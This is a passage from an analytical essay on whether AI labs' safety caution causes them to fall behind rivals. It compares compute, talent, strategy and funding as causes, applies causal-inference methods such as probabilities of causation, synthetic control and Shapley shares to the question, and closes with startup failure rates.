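A lab can also have plenty of chips and use them badly. xAI had planned to train its next model by joining three data centre campuses into one cluster. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of reports by Bloomberg and The Information, explains what went wrong. The first campus, Colossus 1, was more than ten miles from the other two, so data took too long to travel between them, and old networking equipment added to the delay. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of Nvidia chips, and because fast chips have to wait for slow ones in a joint training run, the older chips slowed the whole cluster.

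According to the same account, Colossus delivered only about 11% of its chips' theoretical maximum computation, while rival labs managed 40%. At those rates, a gigawatt of xAI's capacity would do as much useful work as 275 megawatts of a rival's. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, gave up on using Colossus 1 itself and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). xAI's infrastructure failure thus eased the compute shortage at Anthropic, a more cautious rival.

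A shortage of compute can look like caution because a lab with too few chips may have to limit who can use its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but gave access only to selected partners, citing the risk that people would use it for hacking. In a memo to investors that week, OpenAI pointed to the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a lack of compute may have influenced the decision, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. The suggestion was plausible because Anthropic had had outages in the preceding months and had cut support for outside agent platforms such as OpenClaw.

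If Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve Mythos to everyone, it would have restricted the model even if it had been reckless, and safety doesn't account for all of the lead that Amodei says it gave up. But the shortage may not have been decisive, because most customers would probably have received smaller models distilled from the large one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Safety and the shortage could both have been real motives, and Anthropic's managers may not know themselves what they would have done with twice as many chips.

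### Talent

Much of what a lab knows about training large models is in the heads of a few people. They remember which experiments failed and what to do when a training run becomes unstable. When they leave, their successors have to relearn some of this, and a rival may learn it sooner. Unlike most causes of delay, departures can be traced to particular people and dates, so an outsider can check whether they happened before or after the lab fell behind.

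xAI is the best-documented case of 2026. Electrek (2026) counted in March that of the 12 people who had founded the company with Elon Musk in 2023, ten had gone. Departures sped up in February. Jimmy Ba, whose research had been critical to the development of Grok, resigned amid reported tension over demands to improve the models' performance, and Tony Wu left in the same week. Musk then announced that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, Fortune (2026) reported.

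The February departures cannot have caused Grok 5's first delay, because the model had already missed its planned launch at the end of 2025. The tension before Ba's resignation suggests that poor performance was driving people out, and their absence could then have delayed the model further. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that by April some xAI staff were using Claude for coding because Grok was less effective.

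Google shows a similar loop, in which low morale can delay a model and the delay then lowers morale. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former employees of Google's DeepMind lab said poor morale contributed to late releases. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* describes engineers who were frustrated by the delay itself and were leaving, some for Anthropic. Unless someone measured morale before the trouble began, it is hard to say how much of the delay low morale caused.

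Caution may attract recruits to a lab, as Amodei claims, but it may also drive away researchers who mainly want to train the largest possible model and find pauses and restrictions tiresome. The two effects could leave the number of staff unchanged but still change who works there.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic's example influences other companies more when Anthropic is the leading lab. That makes the movement from Google to Anthropic hard to interpret. An engineer might move for the safety practices, the better models or the chance to work somewhere that isn't months behind schedule. The hire counts as a benefit of caution only if the safety practices were the reason.

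### Strategy

Every lab has to decide which abilities to improve first, how large its models should be and which products to build around them. A bad choice may go unnoticed for a year, until a rival's different choice succeeds. Correcting it then takes months, because the lab has to collect new data, build new tools and move people between teams. The usual sign of a bad choice is that the lab does well at some things and badly at one that has become important.

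Google had such a record in 2026. It looked strong at the end of 2025, when Gemini 3 beat rival models on many benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI then gained ground in business, and coding turned out to be the most important ability. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) describes Google's response in April. Kavukcuoglu was trying to unite the company's separate internal coding tools on one platform, Antigravity. DeepMind formed a new coding team under the engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, also worked on the problem. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined a coding "strike team", according to Fortune.

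Adding so many groups may have slowed the work. Employees quoted in Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* complained of several layers of stakeholders and of overlapping coding projects at DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams. This structure could delay almost anything that needs all those divisions to agree.

While customers waited for the flagship, however, Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days. A company-wide slowdown would probably have delayed those too, so the problem seems to have been specific to the flagship. Such a pattern can't rule out safety work as the cause, because dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models, and a lab that held back only its riskiest model would also keep releasing small ones. In Google's case, the reports that the flagship had missed internal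 coding goals are better evidence of the cause than the pattern of releases.

Meta's trouble with Llama 4 shows that chips and money don't protect a lab from bad choices. In October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a larger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere. The first two versions disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest, Behemoth. In June, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a rebuilt AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which recruited heavily from rivals.

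Caution is an unlikely explanation for Llama 4's poor reception, because Meta let anyone download the models' weights, which is close to the opposite of withholding them. Meta then changed its leadership, staff and spending all at once, so its later recovery, to second place on Arena's general board in November 2026, doesn't show which of the three had been the problem.

The same people often decide both a lab's strategy and how cautious it is. Managers who want many departments to approve each decision will probably require more safety reviews and release products more slowly. If their lab falls behind, it will be easy to blame the safety reviews, even if the approvals for pricing and branding took longer. The managers' preference for many approvals is a confounder. Dropping the safety reviews would save only the time those reviews took, and the lab would still be slow.

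### Funding

A lab has to pay for chips and data centres long before its models earn anything. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, compares the economics of labs to those of infrastructure companies rather than software startups. It argues that companies that own several stages of the business, from hardware to consumer products, have an advantage because they can subsidise early model development. A lab without a parent company of this kind must raise the money from investors. If it can't, it trains a smaller model, waits, or sells part of itself.

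Clear cases of a leading lab falling behind for lack of money are rare. A company looking for investors has good reason to hide that it can't afford its next model, and the leading labs had access to enormous sums in 2026. Anthropic is a milder case, in which the lab was limited by how much it dared to spend. At a conference in late 2025, Amodei spoke of a "genuine dilemma" and said that some companies were taking too much risk, according to Mint. A lab that orders too many chips may go bankrupt if demand disappoints, but if it orders too few, it can't serve its customers or train its next model on time.

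By April 2026, Anthropic seemed to have ordered too little compute. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim thought that OpenAI had been right to commit to more and that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. OpenAI mocked Anthropic's caution on the same grounds in its memo.

This caution was financial. A lab could spend recklessly on chips and still be careful about safety, or the reverse. But the same chief executive makes both decisions, and people call both "caution". If Anthropic had fallen behind in 2026 for lack of chips, a headline saying that caution had held it back would have been true, but many readers would have wrongly concluded that safety work was the cause.

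The compute shortage didn't keep Anthropic from gaining on OpenAI commercially. By August, Wheatley (2026) was describing OpenAI, which had more compute, as the lab in trouble (*OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*). To get more compute, Anthropic rented Colossus 1. It also agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of chips from AMD, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. When a supplier finances its own customer, it makes little sense to ask whether the customer was short of money or chips.

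Differences in funding can make caution look harmful even when caution has no effect. Suppose some labs are rich and others poor, and their safety decisions don't affect how they fare. The poor labs hold back models more often because they can't afford to serve them to everyone, and they stall more often because they can't afford large training runs. Labs that hold back models will therefore tend to stall more often than labs that don't, even though lack of money causes both.

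| Labs | Hold back models | Of these, stall | Release freely | Of these, stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rich labs | 5 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 25 poor labs | 20 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| All 50 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 8 |

A fifth of the rich labs and four fifths of the poor ones stall, whether or not they hold back models. But someone who doesn't know which labs are poor will see that 68% of the labs that hold back models stall, compared with 32% of the others, and conclude that holding back models more than doubles the risk of stalling.

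Controlling for funding can also be a mistake. If investors abandon a lab because it keeps pausing, its lack of money is a mediator, meaning it is one of the ways the pauses set the lab back. Comparing the lab only with other poorly funded labs would hide that harm. An outsider has to know why the money was missing to choose the right comparison. Anthropic's record stock market listing suggests that its reputation for caution didn't scare investors away in 2026, though nobody knows how much a less cautious Anthropic would have raised.

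### How many days each cause is worth

A lab's shortage of compute is easier to compare with a pause if both are in days. Suppose the compute that goes into the largest training runs grows fivefold every year. A lab with less compute than the leader then reaches the leader's present level after some delay. If the leader has r times as much, the delay in years is the t for which 5^t = r, so

t = ln(r) / ln(5)

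A lab that uses 10% of its compute for safety has 90% left for everything else. An otherwise identical lab that uses none for safety has 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much compute for that other work. The formula gives 0.065 years, or 24 days. The 10% is an example, since no lab publishes the true share.

OpenAI's April memo gives an example of an ordinary gap in compute. OpenAI claimed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw.) The ratio is 1.36, for which the formula gives 0.19 years, or 69 days.

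Fivefold growth is an assumption, and the memo suggests that capacity grew more slowly. Kim reports that OpenAI told investors it had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. With slower growth, a lab takes longer to close the same gap. The table shows the result at both rates, along with the delays that need no conversion.

| Cause | Days behind at fivefold growth | Days behind at threefold growth |
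|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute spent on safety | 24 | 35 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, if every day counts | 42 | 42 |
| 1.4 gigawatts against 1.9 | 69 | 101 |
| Google's missing flagship, June to October | 105–134 | 105–134 |
| Chips working at 11% against 40% | 293 | 429 |

The first three lags are within a factor of three of one another. A modest safety budget, a six-week pause and an ordinary difference in chip supply could each put a lab between three weeks and three and a half months behind. An outsider who knew only the length of a lag in that range would have little basis for saying which of the three caused it.

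The figure for inefficient chips, 293 days, is much larger, and there is reason to think it is too large. On 1 September 2026, xAI's best model was 6.3 points below the leader on Epoch AI's index. At the index's recent pace, that is a gap of about 164 days, a little over half the figure in the table. xAI may have used its newer clusters more efficiently, or made up for the waste by using a very large number of chips. The formula may also give compute too much weight, since better methods and data improve models as well.

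If compute alone had determined progress, Anthropic would have been about ten weeks behind OpenAI, but in September the two were close to level on Epoch AI's index. Either Anthropic gained time in some other way, or the capacity figures were a poor guide to how much compute each lab used for training.

The second possibility is quite likely. Capacity includes the chips that answer customers' requests, and a lab with more customers has less left for training. It is also unclear which chips to count as a lab's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models should count as OpenAI's. OpenAI historically received only 20% of that revenue and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

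The figures also come from a rival. OpenAI sent the memo in the week that Anthropic announced Mythos, while Anthropic was considering a public offering, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI was moving towards an offering of its own (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI knows its own capacity but had to estimate Anthropic's, and it had reason to choose a low estimate. The lag falls from 69 days to 39 if Anthropic had 1.6 gigawatts, and rises to 104 if it had 1.2. An error of 0.2 gigawatts either way changes the lag by about a month, which is more than the effect of a 10% safety budget.

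OpenAI's forecast has a similar weakness. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach seven or eight gigawatts by the end of 2027 and itself to reach the low double digits, and it described its lead as widening. The lead would widen in gigawatts, but the delay depends on the ratio between the two companies' capacities. If OpenAI had ten gigawatts and Anthropic had eight, the ratio would be only 1.25, which corresponds to a delay of 51 days. OpenAI's lead in time would then shrink even as its lead in gigawatts quadrupled.

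Another way of converting compute into time gives somewhat smaller lags at first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a lab with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to split among many parallel experiments. Speed would then grow roughly with the square root of compute. A lab that gives up 10% of its compute would work about 5% more slowly and lose 19 days in a year. A lab with 1.4 gigawatts against 1.9 would lose 52 days.

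On this view, the losses accumulate. After two years at the same ratio, the lab would have lost 38 or 104 days, whereas the earlier formula keeps the lag constant as long as the ratio and the growth rate stay the same. Parrack was comparing American labs with Chinese ones, at equal capability and with AI doing part of the research, so the square root is only a rough guide to competition between two American labs. But whether losses accumulate matters for judging caution, because a permanent safety budget that sets a lab back 19 days in its first year could set it back three months after five, while the delay from a single pause would not grow.

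All these estimates count only chips as safety overhead. The formula understates the loss if a lab also moves its best engineers to security work, and overstates it if good monitoring prevents an accident. The 42-day figure for Anthropic's delay is probably also too high, because research continued during that time.

Even with exact figures, very different causes could produce almost the same lag. At fivefold annual growth, a lab that spent 10% of its compute on safety and also lost a full six weeks to a pause would be 66 days behind. A lab that did neither but had 1.4 gigawatts of compute to its rival's 1.9 would be 69 days behind. The three-day difference is far too small to measure.

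## What a single lab's stall can and cannot prove

Whether safety work was decisive for a stalled lab depends on how the lab would have done without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits the standard statistical notation for this comparison to Donald Rubin. Each lab has two potential results, one with a given policy and one without it, and the policy's effect on that lab is the difference between them. If a lab with strict testing ranks fourth on an index and would have ranked second without the testing, the testing lowered its rank by two places. But only one of the two results ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

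He also stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. "Without its safety policy" could mean doing no safety work at all, or doing as much as the lab's rivals do. A lab that did none would probably lose weeks to break-ins and lawsuits. The same policy could therefore speed a lab up compared with doing no safety work and slow it down compared with following a rival's policy.

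The alternative also has to be one the lab could have had. In Holland's example, a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score in this sense, but the student's race or gender can't. A six-week pause is like schooling, since the managers could have decided against it. A cautious culture is harder to classify. If the founders set up a lab because they were worried about AI, a version without that worry would have had different founders and staff, and it's unclear in what sense it would be the same lab. Claims about particular decisions are therefore easier to assess than claims about a lab's whole character.

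Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off to see what it controls. This works if the result without the treatment doesn't depend on when it is measured, and if earlier treatment has no lasting effect. AI labs meet neither condition, because the frontier moves every few weeks and a lab that drops a policy keeps the staff, habits and models it acquired while the policy was in place.

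The other way is to compare averages across many labs, ideally after assigning the treatment at random. This estimates the average effect on a population of labs rather than the effect on one lab. The average would help predict how other cautious labs will fare, but it doesn't settle what happened to this one.

### The chance that caution was decisive

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how much we can learn about a single case from an average. Its measure is the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that a cautious lab that stalled would have kept its position without the caution.

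Let c be the share of cautious labs that stall and n the share of other labs that stall. If no confounder is at work, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

lowest = (c − n) / c, or 0 if n is larger than c

highest = c or 1 − n, whichever is smaller, divided by c

Suppose 60% of cautious labs stall and 50% of otherwise comparable labs do. The share of stalled cautious labs that would not have stalled without their caution could then be anywhere from 17% (0.1/0.6) to 83% (0.5/0.6). More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because it remains even when both percentages are known exactly.

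Suppose we sort 100 labs by how each would do under both policies. The range arises because the percentages fix how many labs stall under each policy, but not how many stall under both.

| How 100 labs would fare | If caution never helps | If caution helps and harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stall either way | 50 | 10 |
| Stall only if cautious | 10 | 50 |
| Stall only if not cautious | 0 | 40 |
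| Never stall | 40 | 0 |
| Total that stall if cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Total that stall if not cautious | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that caution was decisive in a stall | 10 in 60, or 17% | 50 in 60, or 83% |

The first column assumes that caution never prevents a stall. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It narrows the range to a single value, 17%.

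The assumption is doubtful for AI labs, since safety work can also prevent accidents and thefts and attract recruits. If it keeps even a few labs from falling behind in these ways, the true figure is above 17%.

How far the chance is above that minimum depends on how many labs caution saves from stalling. With the same 60% and 50%, if caution saves s labs in every 100, it must cause s + 10 others to stall, so the chance that it was decisive in a given stall is (s + 10)/60. That chance is 25% if caution saves five labs and 50% if it saves 20.

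A critic who insists that caution never helps a lab must accept the lowest estimate of how many stalls it caused, under which five in six of the cautious labs that stalled would have stalled anyway. A defender who believes that caution keeps many labs from stalling must accept, given these percentages, that it causes even more to stall.

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a drug killed a particular patient. In a civil case the claimant typically has to show that causation is more probable than not (above 50%), as *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) explains. A range of 17% to 83% doesn't settle whether a case meets that standard. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether the exposed group's risk is more than double that of the others, because the lowest possible probability of causation is then above 50%. In the example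 the risk is only 1.2 times as high. When half of the other labs stall, the cautious labs' risk can't be more than double, so even if every cautious lab stalled, the chance that caution caused any one stall would be exactly 50%.

All of this assumes no confounding. Tian and Pearl show that without that assumption, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the records show about which labs were cautious and which stalled. In the earlier example of 25 rich and 25 poor labs, 68% of the labs that held back models stalled, compared with 32% of those that released freely. The simple formula gives a lowest value of 0.36/0.68, or 53%, which is high enough to win a civil case. But the true value is zero, because holding back models had no effect on any lab in that example.

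Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show what could narrow the range. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned a drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not assigned it. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, although the estimate from the experiment alone is 12.5%. Applying this reasoning to AI labs would require assigning safety policies to them at random, which nobody is going to do.

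### When either cause would have been enough

Caution can contribute to a stall even when its probability of necessity is zero. Suppose a lab must launch its model by March to keep its place on an index. Its safety tests run until June, and the chips it needs to serve the model also arrive in June. Either delay alone would have made the lab miss the deadline, so neither was necessary for the stall, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing caused it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined.

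Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. By that test, neither the tests nor the late chips caused the lab's stall, because either delay alone would have produced it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. Under the paper's definition, we can test one cause while supposing that the other was absent, provided this doesn't interfere with the process by which the first produced its effect. Without the second match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Applied to the lab, this definition counts both the tests and the late chips as causes of the stall.

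Safety work can contribute to a lab's stall even if the lab would have stalled without it. A manager deciding whether to drop the tests needs to know that the lab would have stalled anyway, because dropping them alone would not have kept it from falling behind. But a historian explaining why the model came out in June would have to mention the tests.

In other cases, one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Because the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause, though she plainly broke the bottle. Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed, but only as they actually were. Billy's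 rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause.

A lab might cancel its best model in March on safety grounds, when its main investor would have withdrawn in April and ended the project anyway. Caution still caused the loss of the model, even though the lab would have ended up without it either way. The investor never actually stopped the project, and if we hold that fact fixed, the model would have come out had the lab not cancelled it.

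Halpern's rule is stricter in the case where the tests and chips both finished in June. Removing the tests changes nothing if the chips are still late, as they actually were, and removing the chip delay changes nothing if the tests stay. The model comes out by March only if both delays are removed, so the rule counts each one as just part of a cause. The two definitions disagree about what to call the tests, but under either one the lab would have gained no time by dropping the tests alone.

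People can also agree on a definition and still disagree about a case, because they take different things for granted. Halpern and Pearl point out that an analysis of a forest fire usually omits the oxygen in the air, and a factor omitted from the causal model can't be identified as a cause. A critic of caution may treat a chip shortage as background, like the oxygen, since every lab is short of chips, and blame safety tests for the stall. The lab's safety team may blame the shortage instead, because they consider testing a normal part of building an AI model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that these judgments are partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl see an advantage in making the choice of causal model explicit, because people can then argue about which one represents the situation better.

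### Dividing the blame

There is often no single correct way to divide a lag between its causes. For example, a lab might have half its rival's compute and use 20% of it for safety, while the rival uses none for safety. If progress is proportional to the compute left over and the rival makes 100 points of progress, the lab makes 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 and is 60 points behind.

Removing the safety overhead takes the lab from 40 points to 50, which suggests that the overhead explains 10 points of the 60-point gap. But if we first give the lab as much compute as its rival, it goes from 40 to 80, and removing the overhead then adds the last 20.

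| Cause | Points gained if removed first | Points gained if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety overhead | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Shortage of compute | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The last column is the Shapley average, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of removal. It treats the causes alike, and its shares add up to 60 points. Neither of the first two columns does both. Still, it is only one convention for dividing the gap, and others are just as consistent. Dividing the gap in proportion to the logarithms of the two factors, for example, assigns 14.6 points to overhead.

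The figures of 10 and 20 are more useful than their average because each applies to a choice a lab might face. A lab that can't get more chips would gain 10 points by dropping its safety work, while a lab with plenty of chips loses 20 points by doing the same safety work. No lab faces a choice that would gain or lose it 15 points. The loss in points depends on the order in which the two causes are counted, because their effects multiply. As a proportion, the loss is the same in either order, since overhead takes away a fifth of the lab's output with or without the extra compute.

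The geneticist Richard Lewontin described the general problem when his colleagues were trying to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's share by counting his bricks. But when one man only makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much each contributed in an individual case.

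Geneticists had tried to avoid this by asking how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question from how much of one plant's height is due to its genes, and that its answer depends on which genes and environments the population contains.

The same would happen with labs. If every lab used 20% of its compute for safety, safety would explain none of the differences between them, even though it would reduce each lab's output by a fifth. If a few labs then stopped, safety would explain some of the differences, even though its effect on the other labs had not increased. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) agrees that analysis of variance measures the importance of causes badly, but argues that a better definition can cover both single cases and populations.

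### Adjusting away the effect

If caution makes labs stall by reducing their funding or staff, holding funding or staff fixed hides part of that effect, and sometimes all of it. Suppose investors dislike caution, so 60 of 100 cautious labs end up poorly funded, compared with 20 of 100 others. Poorly funded labs stall 70% of the time and well-funded ones 30%, and caution makes no further difference. Overall, 54 of the cautious labs stall, compared with 38 of the others, but among labs with the same level of funding, the cautious ones stall no more often.

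| Labs | Poorly funded | Of these, stall | Well funded | Of these, stall | Stall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cautious | 60 | 42 | 40 | 12 | 54 |
| 100 others | 20 | 14 | 80 | 24 | 38 |

Caution raises the number of stalls from 38 to 54, entirely by driving investors away. An analyst who compares only labs with the same funding will find that cautious and incautious labs stall at the same rate, 70% if poorly funded and 30% if well funded, and will wrongly conclude that caution doesn't cause stalls.

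The same table could also arise if caution is harmless. If the labs were cautious because they were poor, as in the earlier example of 50 labs, funding is a confounder and the analyst is right to hold it fixed. The numbers are identical whether or not caution does harm, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two cases. We can distinguish them if we know whether the money ran out before or after the lab became cautious.

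Holland separates variables set before the treatment from those set afterwards, which the treatment may have influenced. This suggests adjusting for a lab's funding and staff just before it adopted the policy, but not for later changes in them. This is hard to do for a lab that was cautious from the day it opened, because it has no earlier funding to adjust for.

Adjusting for later funding can also make caution look better than it is. If investors dislike caution, a cautious lab that is still well funded probably has some other advantage, such as an unusually good product, that also protects it from stalling. An analyst who compares it with an equally well-funded lab that isn't cautious will then mistake the benefit of that advantage for a benefit of caution.

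Holding funding fixed makes sense if the question is only whether tests and pauses slow researchers down, since investors' reactions are irrelevant to that. But the answer can't support a claim about whether caution is competitive, because losing investors can also make a cautious lab fall behind.

### Building a comparison from rival labs

Other labs' results might be used to estimate how a lab would have done without its safety work, which can't be observed directly. Economists use a method called synthetic control when a policy affects a single country or region. They find a weighted mix of unaffected places that closely tracked the affected one before the policy, and use that mix to estimate what would have happened without the policy. For instance, a mix of about 30% OpenAI and 70% Meta would match Google's September score on Epoch AI's index, though a usable mix would have to match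 Google over many months. If Google then adopted a strict safety policy and fell behind the mix, the gap would be the policy's estimated effect.

A gap could also arise by chance. To check, researchers run a placebo test, in which they pretend each of the other units adopted the policy and calculate its gap. If the policy mattered, the true gap should be large compared with the others. *Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) describes the p-value as the rank of the true gap divided by the total number of units.

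With six developers, say the five American firms and one Chinese lab, the best possible rank is first out of six, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%, however far the cautious lab falls behind. If its policy had no effect and the labs were otherwise alike, it would still have the largest gap one time in six. Researchers usually require a p-value of 5% or less, which would take at least 20 developers. When the required level is below one over the number of units, the test has no power, according to *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024).

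In practice there would be fewer than six labs. Researchers often drop units whose record before the policy can't be matched well, and they have to drop those that the policy may have affected indirectly. OpenAI paused training in the same autumn as Anthropic, so it is a poor example of a lab that didn't pause. Without it, the lowest possible p-value rises to 20%. The remaining labs aren't independent either, since a rival used in the comparison may sign the customers that the cautious lab refuses.

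A leading lab is especially hard to match because no weighted average of lower scores can reach its score. Anthropic, for example, had the highest score on Epoch AI's index on 1 September. *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020) warns that if the weighted average doesn't reproduce the affected unit before the intervention, a significant difference afterwards is not a sign of a causal effect. The leader might have drifted back towards the others anyway.

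Even a perfect match and a huge gap would show only that something happened to the lab around the time the policy began. If its chief scientist resigned that month, the gap would include the effects of both the resignation and the policy.

### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

People who study single cases can reasonably reply that explaining one event doesn't require a large sample. Investigators can work out why a particular bridge collapsed by following the steps from cause to effect, and someone with access to a lab's records could do the same. They could check whether safety tests delayed the launch, whether the delay lost customers, and whether losing those customers left the lab short of money for its next model. Political scientists call this process tracing.

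In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) calculated how much such evidence can add under nearly ideal conditions. They assumed that the cause works through a single chain of steps, that researchers know from experiments how strongly each step affects the next, and that nothing confounds the links between steps. They found that evidence about the steps can rule a cause out completely but usually can't prove it.

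A hypothetical case with the earlier percentages shows why. Suppose caution can stall a lab only by making it miss its slot on a shared cluster, nothing else makes a lab miss its slot, and every lab that misses its slot stalls. Of 100 cautious labs, 20 miss their slots and stall. The other 80 keep their slots, but half of them stall for unrelated reasons, so 60 stall in all.

If a stalled lab kept its slot, caution had nothing to do with the stall. Researchers call this a hoop test because an explanation must pass it to remain possible. If the lab missed its slot, the chance that caution was decisive is 50%, even though every step is on record. Without the caution, the lab would have been like any other lab with a slot, and half of those stall. Under the formulas of Dawid and colleagues, no chain of evidence can raise the lowest possible value of that chance above 50% when half of the other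 labs stall.

Most chains are less informative than this one. If a chain has very many equally strong steps and the investigator finds that all of them occurred, the lowest value rises only from 17% to about 28%. Dawid and colleagues also show that the probability for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for its links. A story with four causal links, each 80% likely to be right, therefore has only a 41% chance of being right overall, although each link sounds convincing by itself.

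Where an investigator looks in the causal chain also matters. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first and last have fallen, and ask whether the first brought down the last. Without further evidence, the lowest possible probability that it did is 46.1%. Seeing that the second domino fell raises this only to 46.3%, because that was expected anyway, while seeing that the middle one fell raises it to 50.1%. For a lab, confirming that it ran long safety tests is like looking at the second domino. Learning whether the launch team was ready and waiting for the results would be more informative.

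Real labs don't meet the ideal conditions, because caution acts through several causal chains at once. It may delay a launch, attract a researcher and put off an investor. An investigator who follows only the delayed launch will miss what the researcher contributed. But *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow the range of possible probabilities even when only part of the causal structure is known.

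Dawid and colleagues find that it usually helps more to know the circumstances in which a cause is strong or weak. In the example of the missed slot, the 50% came entirely from other causes of stalls. Suppose the investigator establishes that this lab had secure funding, enough chips, a stable staff and a model that customers wanted, and that only 5% of such labs stall without caution. The chance that caution was decisive then rises from 50% to 95%, even without new evidence about the slot.

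A causal claim about a single lab can therefore succeed when the mechanism is documented and little else could explain the stall. Suppose a lab leads an index and has a finished model, paying customers waiting for it, and idle chips to serve it. The board withholds the model for a year, citing safety in minutes written at the time, and the lab drops to fourth. When the board relents, the same model goes on sale and the waiting customers sign up within a week. This is close to Holland's example of flicking a light switch, and few people would ask for a larger sample. But the judgment depends on knowing that the chips were idle and the model was ready, and outsiders usually lack this information, though the lab's managers would have it.

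## How often startups and AI labs fail anyway

The chance that a lab stalled because of its caution depends on how often similar labs stall without being cautious. Nobody publishes that rate for frontier labs. The closest substitutes are failure rates for other new companies and the short record of startups that tried to build leading AI models.

### Closed businesses, unpaid founders and investors' losses

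Of the US businesses that opened in the year to March 2024, 22.1% had closed by March 2025, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics data, reported in LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*. The share that had closed was 48.6% after five years and 65.3% after ten.

These closure rates change little over time. Based on the long-run averages for 1994 to 2022 in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), 50.8% of businesses closed within five years and 66.1% within ten. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of businesses that opened one year before LendingTree's five-year group survived five years, so 48.4% closed.

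The bureau counts establishments rather than companies. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that an establishment is usually a single physical location and that one firm can own many. The bureau therefore records a closure when a thriving restaurant chain shuts one branch, but counts a software company as surviving if it abandons its plans and keeps its office open.

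Research on venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, uses other definitions of failure. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) looked at how much cash founders of venture-backed companies received when their company went public or was acquired. Almost three quarters received nothing. The average was $5.8 million because a few founders made more than $1 billion.

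*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) measured investors' returns on all US startups that received their first round of early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all the money returned.

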